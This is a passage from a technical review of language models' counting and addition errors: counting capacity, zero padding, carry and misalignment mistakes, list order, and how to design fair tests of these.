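A list of n ones sums to n, so a model can find the sum by counting the elements. Padding the list with zeros doesn't change the sum, but the model then has to count only the ones and skip the zeros. The 2024 padding test therefore compared counting identical items with counting one kind of item among distractors.

### What such lists can show

The only difficulty in adding up a list of repeated ones is counting them. Every number has one digit, so there are no columns to line up and none of the carry errors that occur with larger numbers. The tester can vary the number of ones and the number of zeros separately, and can first find out how many ones the model counts correctly when the list has no zeros.

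For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about addition in general. A model can sum ones without knowing that 7 + 8 = 15 or that the 3 in 34 stands for thirty. It can also add well and count badly. Dai and Fan gave three models a starting number and a series of amounts to add or subtract in order, and let them reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5 was fully accurate at 320 amounts, the longest series tested, although it could count only 89 identical letters. Gemini 3.7 Flash became unreliable after 276 amounts but could count 352 letters.

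### How far models can count

Dai and Fan measured counting in 205 models, with tools switched off. Their standard prompt showed the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many times it occurred. They tested each model once at every length, starting from a single letter.

Counting capacity is the number of identical items up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, the researchers marked each answer right or wrong and fitted two accuracy rates, p₁ up to some length τ and p₂ beyond it, with

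p₁ > 1/2 > p₂

The capacity is the τ that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They reported a limit only if two rates fitted clearly better than one. The length of the first wrong answer would be a poor substitute, because that answer is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because many models ran both with and without reasoning.)

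The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, although the test allowed lists of up to 3,000 items. Every measurement that gave a clear result showed a limit.

Capacity has grown much more slowly than the context window, the amount of text a model can take in. The median capacity was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for those from 2026, while the median context window went from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models do much worse than their predecessors. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 could count to 618, but Opus 4.8 could count only to 133. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had capacities between 25 and 50, which fits the limit of about 35 plain ones in the 2024 experiment. The newest models tested date from about August 2026, so later models may do better.

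Accuracy drops sharply near a model's counting limit. GPT-5 was right about 80% of the time at 98 items and about 20% at 107. In the models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, the drop typically spanned a range only a tenth the size of the limit. Five repeats all put GPT-5's limit between 101 and 103 items, but for some other models a single run differed from the rest by 20% to 30%. A small difference between two models' limits is therefore weak evidence that one can count further than the other.

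The separator can matter a great deal. These are the capacities of five models for the letter a:

| Model | Comma | Space | Vertical bar | Section sign (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 | 32 | 17 |

Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity barely changed. Fifteen of the 16 models in the full comparison had a lower capacity with spaces than with commas. The models still ranked in roughly the same order whatever the separator or the repeated item. Dai and Fan didn't try plus signs, so their figures are only a rough guide to sums written as 1+1+1.

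### Reasoning about identical items

Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Sixteen of the reasoning runs ended because the model used up its token budget, but quadrupling the budget for those models would have moved the median change only from zero to one item. Capacity did change substantially for some models, rising by more than half in seven and falling by more than a third in two.

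Their explanation is that identical items give a model no way to mark its place. A model adding 4, 7, 2 and 9 can match each partial sum to the number it has just added, but in a row of identical letters, a count such as "40 so far" doesn't show where to continue.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Dai and Fan classified 697 transcripts that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible steps. In many others, the model wrote out its own copy of the list and reported where that copy ended. Correct answers didn't always come from visible counting either. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped its tally of 198 items at 93, then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. These transcripts are imperfect evidence of what happened inside the models, partly because some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

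### Why the answers are so often round

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, asked Gemini 1.5 to add up ones, to count the ones in rows made only of ones, and to count them in mixed rows where each digit had a 70% chance of being a one. Errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far the most common answer. For the sums and the plain rows, errors were smaller near length 100, where that answer was nearly right. A mixed row of 100 digits has about 70 ones, so an answer of 100 is off by about 30, and errors on those rows grew.

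They suggest that the model was crudely subitising, which means recognising a quantity at a glance without counting it. On this account, the model roughly estimates the list's length and outputs a number that is common in text, such as 100. That would explain why repeating the question doesn't help, since the same rough estimate leads to the same round number.

Dai and Fan also found that models' answers bunched at round numbers once the models had passed their limits. One way this happened was that the model numbered the items in its own copy of the list and stopped at a round total, as it did in 125 of the 697 transcripts with wrong answers.

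Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often made a different kind of error. In 32 of its 47 wrong answers it was exactly 100 too low, for example answering 197 for 297 items. Its last digit was right in 49 of the 56 replies past the limit, which would be very unlikely if it were only estimating the size. The same error was common when the model had to answer in words, so it wasn't a slip in writing the digits of the answer. But this model reasons before it answers, so it may have lost the hundred in its reasoning.

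### Counting ones among zeros

The closest match to the padding test is still Dai and Fan's experiment with target items mixed among others. The six open models they tested, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, got only 10% to 48% of the immediate answers right, although they could count lists of the same length when all items were alike. Length alone therefore can't explain these errors, though it might explain many of the errors in the padded sums from 2024.

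The models' internal activations contained some information about the right answer. Dai and Fan fitted a simple linear formula, called a linear probe, to these activations. It gave the number of targets to within one item in 43% to 86% of trials, and a separate probe gave the total length. In four of the six models, the first probe came within one item more often than the model's own answer.

By contrast, a more capable model, Gemini 3.7 Flash with reasoning, could count up to 326 copies of a digit scattered among other digits, compared with 352 identical letters. If the same holds for sums, zeros may hardly affect the best reasoning models until the lists get very long. However, this result comes from one run of one model, and the task was counting rather than adding.

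### Averages lose the total

Several proposed causes start from attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text. Attention takes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, which preserves proportions but not totals. A model that attended to the whole list at once but had no information about position would represent 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 identically, because half of each list is ones. Real models have information about position, so they can in principle recover the total, but the differences they have to detect become very small.

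Suppose a list has one zero and n ones, all with equal weight. The share of ones is n/(n + 1), and one more 1 raises it by

1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

The values for lists of n and n + 1 ones differ by about 0.008 when n = 10 and 0.0001 when n = 100. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a format with steps of about 0.004 between 0.5 and 1, so two long lists that differ by a single 1 can round to the same value.

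Barbero and colleagues prove a more general version, which they call representational collapse. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequences get longer, the model's final internal states for the two become arbitrarily close, and at limited precision the model can no longer give them different answers. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance.

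In Gemma 7B, an open model, the measured difference between the states for a row of 1s and for the same row with one extra 1 was close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the row contained random digits. In a related copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct.

Collapse plausibly explains errors on long unbroken rows of ones, but it explains the padding result poorly. Models failed on padded sums with 5 to 15 ones, in lists of at most 30 elements, and adding zeros makes a list less repetitive. The proof also doesn't apply directly to sums written as 1+1+1, because plus signs separate the ones.

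### Too many kinds of token

Another theory concerns the number of different tokens, m. A model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, with a fixed number of dimensions, d. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that counting is easy when d is at least m. Each kind of token can then have its own direction at right angles to all the others, and adding up the vectors gives a separate tally for each kind. When m is larger than d, the directions have to overlap, and the tallies interfere with each other.

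In small transformers trained with 16, 32 or 64 embedding dimensions, errors grew as the number of different tokens rose past the number of dimensions. Larger embeddings delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

This is unlikely to explain errors on ones and zeros. A chatbot's vocabulary is much larger than its embedding size, but only tokens in the list can blur the tallies, and these lists contain only two or three distinct tokens. Yehudai and colleagues report that Gemini and Gemma models still performed well when the sequences had only two symbols. That is hard to reconcile with the failures on padded sums and the 10% to 48% on mixed sequences. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since they mainly measured the size of the errors rather than whether the count was exact.

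Yehudai and colleagues also analyse a second way to count, which does matter for long lists. The model attends only to tokens that match the one it is counting. If there are c matches, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the model has to turn that weight back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but harder for large ones, since 1/50 is 0.0200 and 1/51 is 0.0196. They show that the layer doing this conversion has to get wider in proportion to the length of the list. A model of fixed size that counts this way must therefore fail at some length, though nobody has shown that chatbots use this method.

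### A count that doesn't reach the answer

Some researchers argue that the model counts correctly but then fails to use the result. Venkatesh asked five small models how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Yet a linear probe could read the number of apples from the activations almost perfectly, even at the layers where the wrong answer formed. Venkatesh traced that answer to a block about 85% to 93% of the way through the network, and concluded that the block overwrites a correct count.

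For the 1B model, "overwrites" is too strong. Just before the block, the leading candidate was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so it did not track the correct count there either. Removing the block changed the answer for twelve apples from 8 to 16, which is still wrong. The model correctly gave 10 for ten ones and for ten zeros, so this mechanism probably has little to do with lists of digits.

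In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues place the fault at the last step, where a matrix converts the model's final internal state into a score for each possible token. They found that counts below ten were still readable in the final layer, but in directions that don't affect the digit tokens' scores. Adjusting about 0.001% of the parameters raised accuracy by up to 80% across six models. This is better causal evidence than Venkatesh's because the intervention fixed many of the answers. However, it covers only single-digit counts, and most chatbots can count well past ten.

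For longer lists, the best evidence comes from the six open models. Dai and Fan could read the count at every depth they examined as long as the list was within the model's capacity. Beyond that capacity, no layer had the exact count. The reading from the early layers still rose with the true count in all six models, though more slowly, while the reading from the last layer fell. So a model may fail to use a count it has, but past its limit it seems to have only a rough count, which also fits the round answers.

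Being able to read a count from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Dai and Fan changed the readable count at the final position of the prompt, the answer almost never changed, as expected if Sunnam and colleagues are right about the last step. When they changed it at every item, about halfway through the network, the answer shifted in three of the six models.

### Losing the place in a repetitive string

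A model that copies the list while reasoning, or passes it to a calculator, also has to reproduce it exactly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested exact copying with strings of two symbols, like a list of ones padded with zeros. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately the more repetitive the string remained.

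Their explanation is that a model finds its place by searching the original for text that looks like what it has just written. In a repetitive string many places match, so the model can continue from the wrong one. To support this, they trained smaller models with a different position encoding that lines the copy up with the original, and these models copied much better.

Dai and Fan found that two models copied a row of letters exactly up to 420 and 448 items. Beyond that, one left out whole blocks and the other duplicated them. Copying errors are therefore a concern mainly for lists of several hundred elements, and they don't account for the early failures with zeros.

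### Are repeated tokens to blame?

Barbero and colleagues find that repetition makes a task harder, as do Wen and colleagues. In another of Barbero and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. By 300 digits it was answering "one", and alternating ones and zeros seemed to help. For counting, Dai and Fan conclude instead that long runs of identical tokens can't be what limits the count, because mixed sequences are harder than uniform ones.

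These findings are compatible if models fail at the tasks for different reasons. Variety helps a model that has to keep its place or notice a single digit. But a model counting a varied list also has to decide which items to include, and for the six open models that extra work evidently outweighed any benefit. Dai and Fan's result shows that repetition isn't the only cause of miscounting, but leaves open whether it is one cause on long unbroken rows, because their standard lists had a comma after every letter.

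The best-supported explanation for the errors on padded sums with 5 to 15 ones is that the models had only an approximate count of the ones, or had a more accurate count but couldn't turn it into an exact answer. The evidence for this comes from open models that counted letters and words. Outside researchers can't look for the count inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-32k, the two models that failed the original test, because OpenAI has not released their weights.

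## Lists of different integers and the errors that order can cause

A list such as [98, 57, 2, 43] tests place value and carrying, which a list of ones does not. Because the numbers differ in length, the model also has to align them by their last digits.

Most research on how models get such sums wrong doesn't compare different orders of the same list. But it shows which errors are common, and for many of them we can work out whether reordering the list should matter.

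### Writing the first digit before the carry

A model that answers immediately writes the leading digit first, so that digit must include carries from columns it hasn't written yet. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the first digit of the sum is 4 because the units carry into the tens and the tens carry into the hundreds.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models look only one column ahead. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, at the point where each model was about to write the hundreds digit. The probes identified the hundreds digit reliably and the tens digit less well, but they got the units digit right less than 24% of the time at every layer.

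The researchers turned this into a rule. Suppose a model is adding k numbers, and the digits in the next column to the right sum to t. The rule ignores everything further right, except that it allows for a carry from there of between 0 and c = ⌊9k/10⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The carry into the current column is then one of two values:

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

If the two are equal, the rule gives the right carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

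With two numbers, the largest possible carry, c, is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, or 14 if the units carry. Both totals carry 1 to the hundreds, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, which carries 1 only if the units carry, so the rule gives 3 or 4 at random.

When two numbers are added, 9 is the only column sum for which the carry out depends on the carry in. For four numbers there are nine such sums: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28, and a carry of up to 3 from the units could raise that to as much as 31. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 2 or 3, and the first digit of the total is 8 or 9.

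### Predicted and measured accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers for each list length from 2 to 11. The table compares the rule's predictions for the first digit with the share of whole sums that each model got right when the prompt contained no solved example.

| Numbers added | First digit right (predicted) | Whole sum right: Mistral 7B | Whole sum right: Gemma 7B | Whole sum right: Llama 3 8B |
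|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 20.4% | 15.1% | 25.9% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

For two numbers, the measured accuracy on the first digit was close to the prediction, at 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. The prediction falls to 55% for eleven numbers. (The paper prints 54.0%, but its own formula gives 55.0%.)

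The predictions are slightly too high because the formula treats every possible column sum as equally likely. The most common sum of two random digits is 9, which comes up 10% of the time. With random digits, the rule would get the first digit right in 95% of two-number sums and 85% of four-number sums. In a revised version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on performance, yet they report 98.8% for Gemma 2 9B on two numbers, which is above even the original prediction.

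Better evidence comes from sets of 100 two-number sums that differ in where carries occur. When the tens digits didn't sum to 9, Mistral and Gemma got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When they did sum to 9 and the units carried, as in 246 + 155, accuracy fell to 77% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. When they summed to 9 and the units didn't carry, as in 256 + 142, accuracy was 71% for Mistral and 86% for Gemma. The errors therefore occurred where the rule predicts them. But guessing at random would give about 50% in both cases, so the models must have had some information about the units.

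Llama 3 got all of these hard cases right because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. With six-digit numbers, which take two tokens each, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry started two columns to the right of the first token. Longer tokens seem to change where the errors occur without preventing them. According to the published version, the limit applies regardless of model size, but the models it covers have only 2 to 9 billion parameters.

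The one-column rule also can't explain most of the decline in the table. The units digit never needs a carry, yet Gemma got it right in 98% of two-number sums, 58% of four-number sums and 21% of six-number sums. Some of these errors probably follow from a wrong first digit. When a model started the answer to 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tended to continue with 400, getting the other two digits wrong as well. But Gemma still got the hundreds digit right in 66% of the six-number sums, so many of the units errors must have another cause.

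Training may explain why models are better at the leading digits. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when the training answers were written in reverse, with the units first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks did not learn the lower digits at all. These networks had only about 10 million parameters, but the result suggests that training on sums doesn't naturally lead to the method taught in school.

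### Carries as rough estimates

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe the same weakness as a matter of degree. They had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers and calculated what they call the carry potential at each position:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. Errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number and rarest about halfway between two whole numbers. A simple model in which the network estimates Φ with a random error fitted this pattern well (R² = 0.80). The estimated standard deviation of that error was about 0.05.

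An error that small suggests Qwen3 looks more than one column ahead, because with three numbers the second column alone can change Φ by up to 0.27. Errors in the carry still mattered more than errors in the column sum. About 86% of the digits were right originally. Using the true carry with the column sum read from the model's activations raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum with the carry read from the activations raised it only to 90.5%.

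### Long numbers and misalignment

Larger models make carry errors too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models were already making some errors at 20 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Even that version sometimes failed to use code or miscopied the result.

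Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those made by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- A close carry error is a carry from a column that sums to 9, or a missing carry from a column that sums to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of this kind.
- A misalignment error occurs when the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways by some number of places. Most of the mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind.

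The researchers tested for misalignment by shifting one number by up to ten places and checking whether the first six digits of the resulting sum matched the model's answer. A match by chance is very unlikely.

The size of the shift seems to depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which take one digit at a time, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and for long numbers it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors, so three-digit tokens aren't necessarily worse overall.

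Errors on close carries looked largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, then a sum with n close carries should be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The position of the first carry error often matched this formula closely, although several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

### Errors in a single digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) studied longer lists of shorter numbers. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across lists of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected just one digit of the answer, often not the units digit. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on longer lists.

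Their example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, for which a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. They conclude that the model represents numbers digit by digit, not as single quantities. This is supported by probes, which could recover all the digits of a number from Llama 3's activations with 91% accuracy but the number as a whole less than 1% of the time.

The pattern also helps narrow down the causes. A missed carry from the units would turn 833 into 823. An answer of 633 is 200 too low, which looks more like a misread digit. Skipping a number usually changes several digits. For example, leaving out 132 would give 701. Skipped numbers therefore probably explain only a small share of Llama 3's errors on these lists.

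### What stays the same in every order

None of these experiments compared two orders of a longer list, so the predictions below follow from the arithmetic and still need testing.

Reordering a list doesn't change its column sums. In [98, 57, 2, 43], the units sum to 20 and the tens to 18. With four numbers, the one-column rule allows for a carry of up to 3 into the tens. The tens total could then be anywhere from 18 to 21, so the rule doesn't determine whether to carry 1 or 2 into the hundreds. The carry potential is 18/10 + 20/100 = 2.0, exactly on the boundary. By either account, the first digit of 200 is hard to get right in all 24 orders.

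If a model that worked only from column sums failed to predict a carry, it should fail in every variant. The wrong answer might differ each time, because both accounts include some randomness. When the software always picks the most probable token, something in the prompt must determine which answer the model gives, and this could be the order of the list. In that case, answers should change most often for lists whose carry potential is close to a whole number. A tester can check this by calculating Φ for every list.

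A model may instead keep a running sum, adding one number at a time, as models often do when they write out their reasoning. For non-negative integers, even the total number of carries is then independent of the order. Each carry replaces ten in one column with one in the next, which lowers the sum of the digits by 9. San José State University has a page illustrating this with 134 + 672 = 806. The digits of the two numbers sum to 23, there is one carry, and the digits of 806 sum to 23 − 9 = 14. Applying this at every step of a running sum gives:

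number of carries = (sum of all the operands' digits − sum of the total's digits) / 9

The digits of the numbers in [98, 57, 2, 43] add up to 17 + 12 + 2 + 7 = 38, and the digits of their sum, 200, add up to 2. Each carry lowers the digit total by 9, so there must be (38 − 2)/9 = 4 carries. The table shows the running sum in the original and reversed orders.

| Step | Original order | Carries | Reversed order | Carries |
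|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 + 57 = 155 | 2 | 43 + 2 = 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 155 + 2 = 157 | 0 | 45 + 57 = 102 | 2 |
| 3 | 157 + 43 = 200 | 2 | 102 + 98 = 200 | 2 |

Both orders also produce the same number of carries from each column, two from the units and two from the tens, but the carries occur at different steps.

When a list includes negative numbers, its order can change how many carries and borrows the sum requires. For example, 10 − 1 + 1 requires a borrow and then a carry, while 10 + 1 − 1 requires neither.

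### What a new order can change

Reordering a list doesn't change the number of carries, but it can change how many of them are hard to predict. In the original order, the one-column rule requires a guess only once, at 157 + 43, where the tens digits sum to 9. In the reversed order, it requires a guess twice, at 45 + 57 and at 102 + 98. By Bie and colleagues' definition, the original order has two close carries and the reversed order has three. A model that gets 10% of close carries wrong would get the total right 81% of the time in the original order and 73% of the time in the reversed order.

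This can matter only if the model computes partial sums. A tester can see them when the model writes them out, but it is less clear whether the model computes them when it answers immediately. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that models do mental arithmetic at the last token of the prompt, using information transferred from the other tokens. That fits a calculation over the whole list better than a running sum kept as the model reads.

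Misalignment can also depend on order. Apart from GPT-5, the models that Bie and colleagues tested nearly always shifted the second number to the right relative to the first. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the second number by one place has the same effect as putting an extra zero on the end of the first, which gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. If the model makes the same mistake after the numbers are swapped, it gets a different wrong answer, 1,234,560 + 555,555 = 1,790,115.

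Other errors may depend on where a number appears in the text. For example, a model may always skip the number in a certain position, or it may misread a digit in the middle of a long list but read the same digit correctly at the start. If it misreads 57 wherever the number appears, reordering the list won't reveal the problem.

| Error | Effect of a new order | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
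| Misjudging a carry from the column sums | The same columns remain at risk | One digit off by 1, sometimes with later digits changed too |
| Misjudging a carry in a running sum | Different steps are at risk | Often off by 10, 100 or another power of ten |
| Misreading a number wherever it stands | None | Off by the same amount each time |
| Misreading a digit because of its position | A different digit may be wrong | Often one wrong digit |
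| Misaligning a number | A different number may shift | Often far from the true sum |
| Skipping or repeating a number | The model may skip or repeat a different one | Off by exactly that number |

A wrong answer can have several causes. If a model answers 100 for [98, 57, 2, 43], it may have missed a carry or misread a digit, or it may have added only 98 and 2. Its answers to other orders of the list can help distinguish these causes.

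Adding zeros lengthens the list and moves other numbers to new positions, but it leaves the column sums and carries unchanged, and skipping or repeating a zero doesn't affect the total. Zeros might still make carries seem less certain if a model behaves as the one-column rule describes and counts zeros as operands. With four numbers and a column sum of 15, the largest possible incoming carry is 3, so the column reaches at most 18 and carries 1 whatever digits are to its right. Two added zeros raise k to 6 and the assumed maximum incoming carry to 5. The column could then reach 20, so the carry under the rule would be a guess between 1 and 2.

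## Setting up the prompt and the run

A tester can attribute a changed answer to the order or the zeros only if nothing else in the call has changed. The tester therefore has to settle the list format, the way the model answers and several controls before scoring.

### The form of the list

Plus signs, as in 57 + 2 + 43, match the way sums usually appear in text and allow brackets, but negative numbers look awkward (57 + -5). Commas handle negative numbers better. Putting each number on its own line gives every number the same surroundings if a line break also comes before the first number and after the last. Any of these separators will work if the tester uses the same one for every variant, since changing only the separator can change how far a model counts severalfold.

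Reordering a list can change its tokens even when the format stays the same. In [57, 2, 43], the 57 follows a bracket and the other numbers follow a space. Some tokenizers attach a space to the number after it, so reversing this list would change the tokens for 57 and 43 as well as their order. To catch this, the tester can run the tokenizer on both versions, sort the tokens and compare them. A reordered list should contain the same tokens as the source list, and a padded list should contain those tokens plus the ones for the added zeros and separators. If the tokenizer isn't public, the tester can compare the input token counts that the provider reports, though this is a weaker check.

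The instruction should also stay the same, and so should any solved examples in the prompt.

### Immediate answer, reasoning or code

These modes test different things, so each needs its own run. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) got immediate answers to arithmetic problems by telling models to give only the number and showing them ten solved examples. Where the provider allowed it, Greenblatt also started the model's reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue from there. For other models, Greenblatt put the word at the end of the prompt.

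A model asked for an immediate answer may still reason first. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, had nine models count objects in images and reply with a single number. Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and Grok 4.20 used 1,894. Dai and Fan compared 90 models with reasoning switched on and off, and checked how many reasoning tokens each run used. For eight models, the provider had ignored the request to switch reasoning off. Another five used no reasoning tokens in either setting, which left 77 valid comparisons.

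A tester should therefore check that the reported number of reasoning tokens is zero and that the visible reply contains only the answer. In Dai and Fan's counting test, 8.6% of 45,287 replies broke the one-number format, and 1,401 of them contained step-by-step counting or an explanation. Format errors were most common past a model's counting limit, so discarding these replies would remove mostly hard cases and overstate the model's accuracy. It's better to keep them, mark them and report their share. The tester can also decide in advance that a run with more than, say, 5% of such replies doesn't count as a test of immediate answers, though the exact threshold is a matter of judgement.

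Setting a tight limit on output length to stop a model from reasoning can make a formatting problem look like an inability to count. In one of Dai and Fan's experiments, a 128-token limit cut off 400 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 460 replies because the model wrote out its counting in prose. Its apparent counting capacity was 39 to 65 items, compared with at least 320 under a limit of 8,192 tokens.

In reasoning mode, the limit on reply length should be generous and the same for every variant. If a script raised the limit only after a reply ran out of space, padded lists would tend to get more room than their source lists.

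In code mode, the tester should save the code and compare its list with the list in the prompt to distinguish copying errors from other errors. A program that reads the list from a file avoids copying errors, but then the test reveals little about the model.

### How often the answer changes by itself

Repeating the unchanged prompt shows how often the answer varies even when the list stays the same.

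The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, but the same prompt often still gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers inside the model, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

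Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". An immediate answer to a sum has only a few tokens, so it has fewer chances to diverge than an answer with reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on can change the rest of a model's reasoning and affect its accuracy.

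Many commercial models don't offer temperature 0. Dai and Fan found no working temperature control in 33 of 205 models, including the GPT-5 family and recent Claude models. Even where it is available, the setting may not help much. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0 near its counting limit, the results agreed no more often than independent random draws would have.

Jia and colleagues show why the repeats matter. They told models to mark and count the dots in 68 images in one order, then in the opposite order, and they repeated the first order.

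| Model | Same count when the order was repeated | Same count when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |

Flash-Lite changed its count in 35% of images when the order stayed the same and in 56% when it was reversed, so reversal added only about 21 percentage points. Without the repeats, the whole 56% would have seemed to be an effect of order. Part of the increase came from the difficulty of counting backwards. Rotating the image by 180° instead, and letting the model count in the usual direction, reduced the added disagreement to about 10 points.

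Testers who run an open model themselves can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies using software that does its additions in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. Testers then don't need to repeat each prompt, but a model can still be nearly tied between two answers. A model that gives 180 a probability of 51% and 190 a probability of 49% will always answer 180, but almost any change to the prompt could change its answer to 190. Testers can find such cases by recording the probabilities of the leading answers.

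### Controls for added zeros

Zero padding makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can raise or lower accuracy. Greenblatt tested this by asking for immediate answers to 600 arithmetic problems, each with six to eight integers between −99 and 99. One version of the prompt added the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem as filler, and another stated the problem ten times.

| Model | Problem alone | With filler | Problem stated ten times |
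|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The filler contained no information about the problem, yet it raised Opus 4.5's score by 12 points and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 21. The gains probably came from the extra tokens giving the network more positions at which to compute. Greenblatt also checked whether mentioning filler had an effect by itself. On a set of competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with it. When Greenblatt announced filler in the prompt but included none, it scored 45.8%, so the improvement came from the tokens themselves.

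Where the extra tokens go also matters. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%, while filler before the question didn't help. The researchers could also read intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, from the model's internal states at the filler positions. Zeros at the end of a list might therefore help a model in a way that zeros at the start can't, because the model has read all the other numbers by the time it reaches them. Nobody seems to have tested this with zeros.

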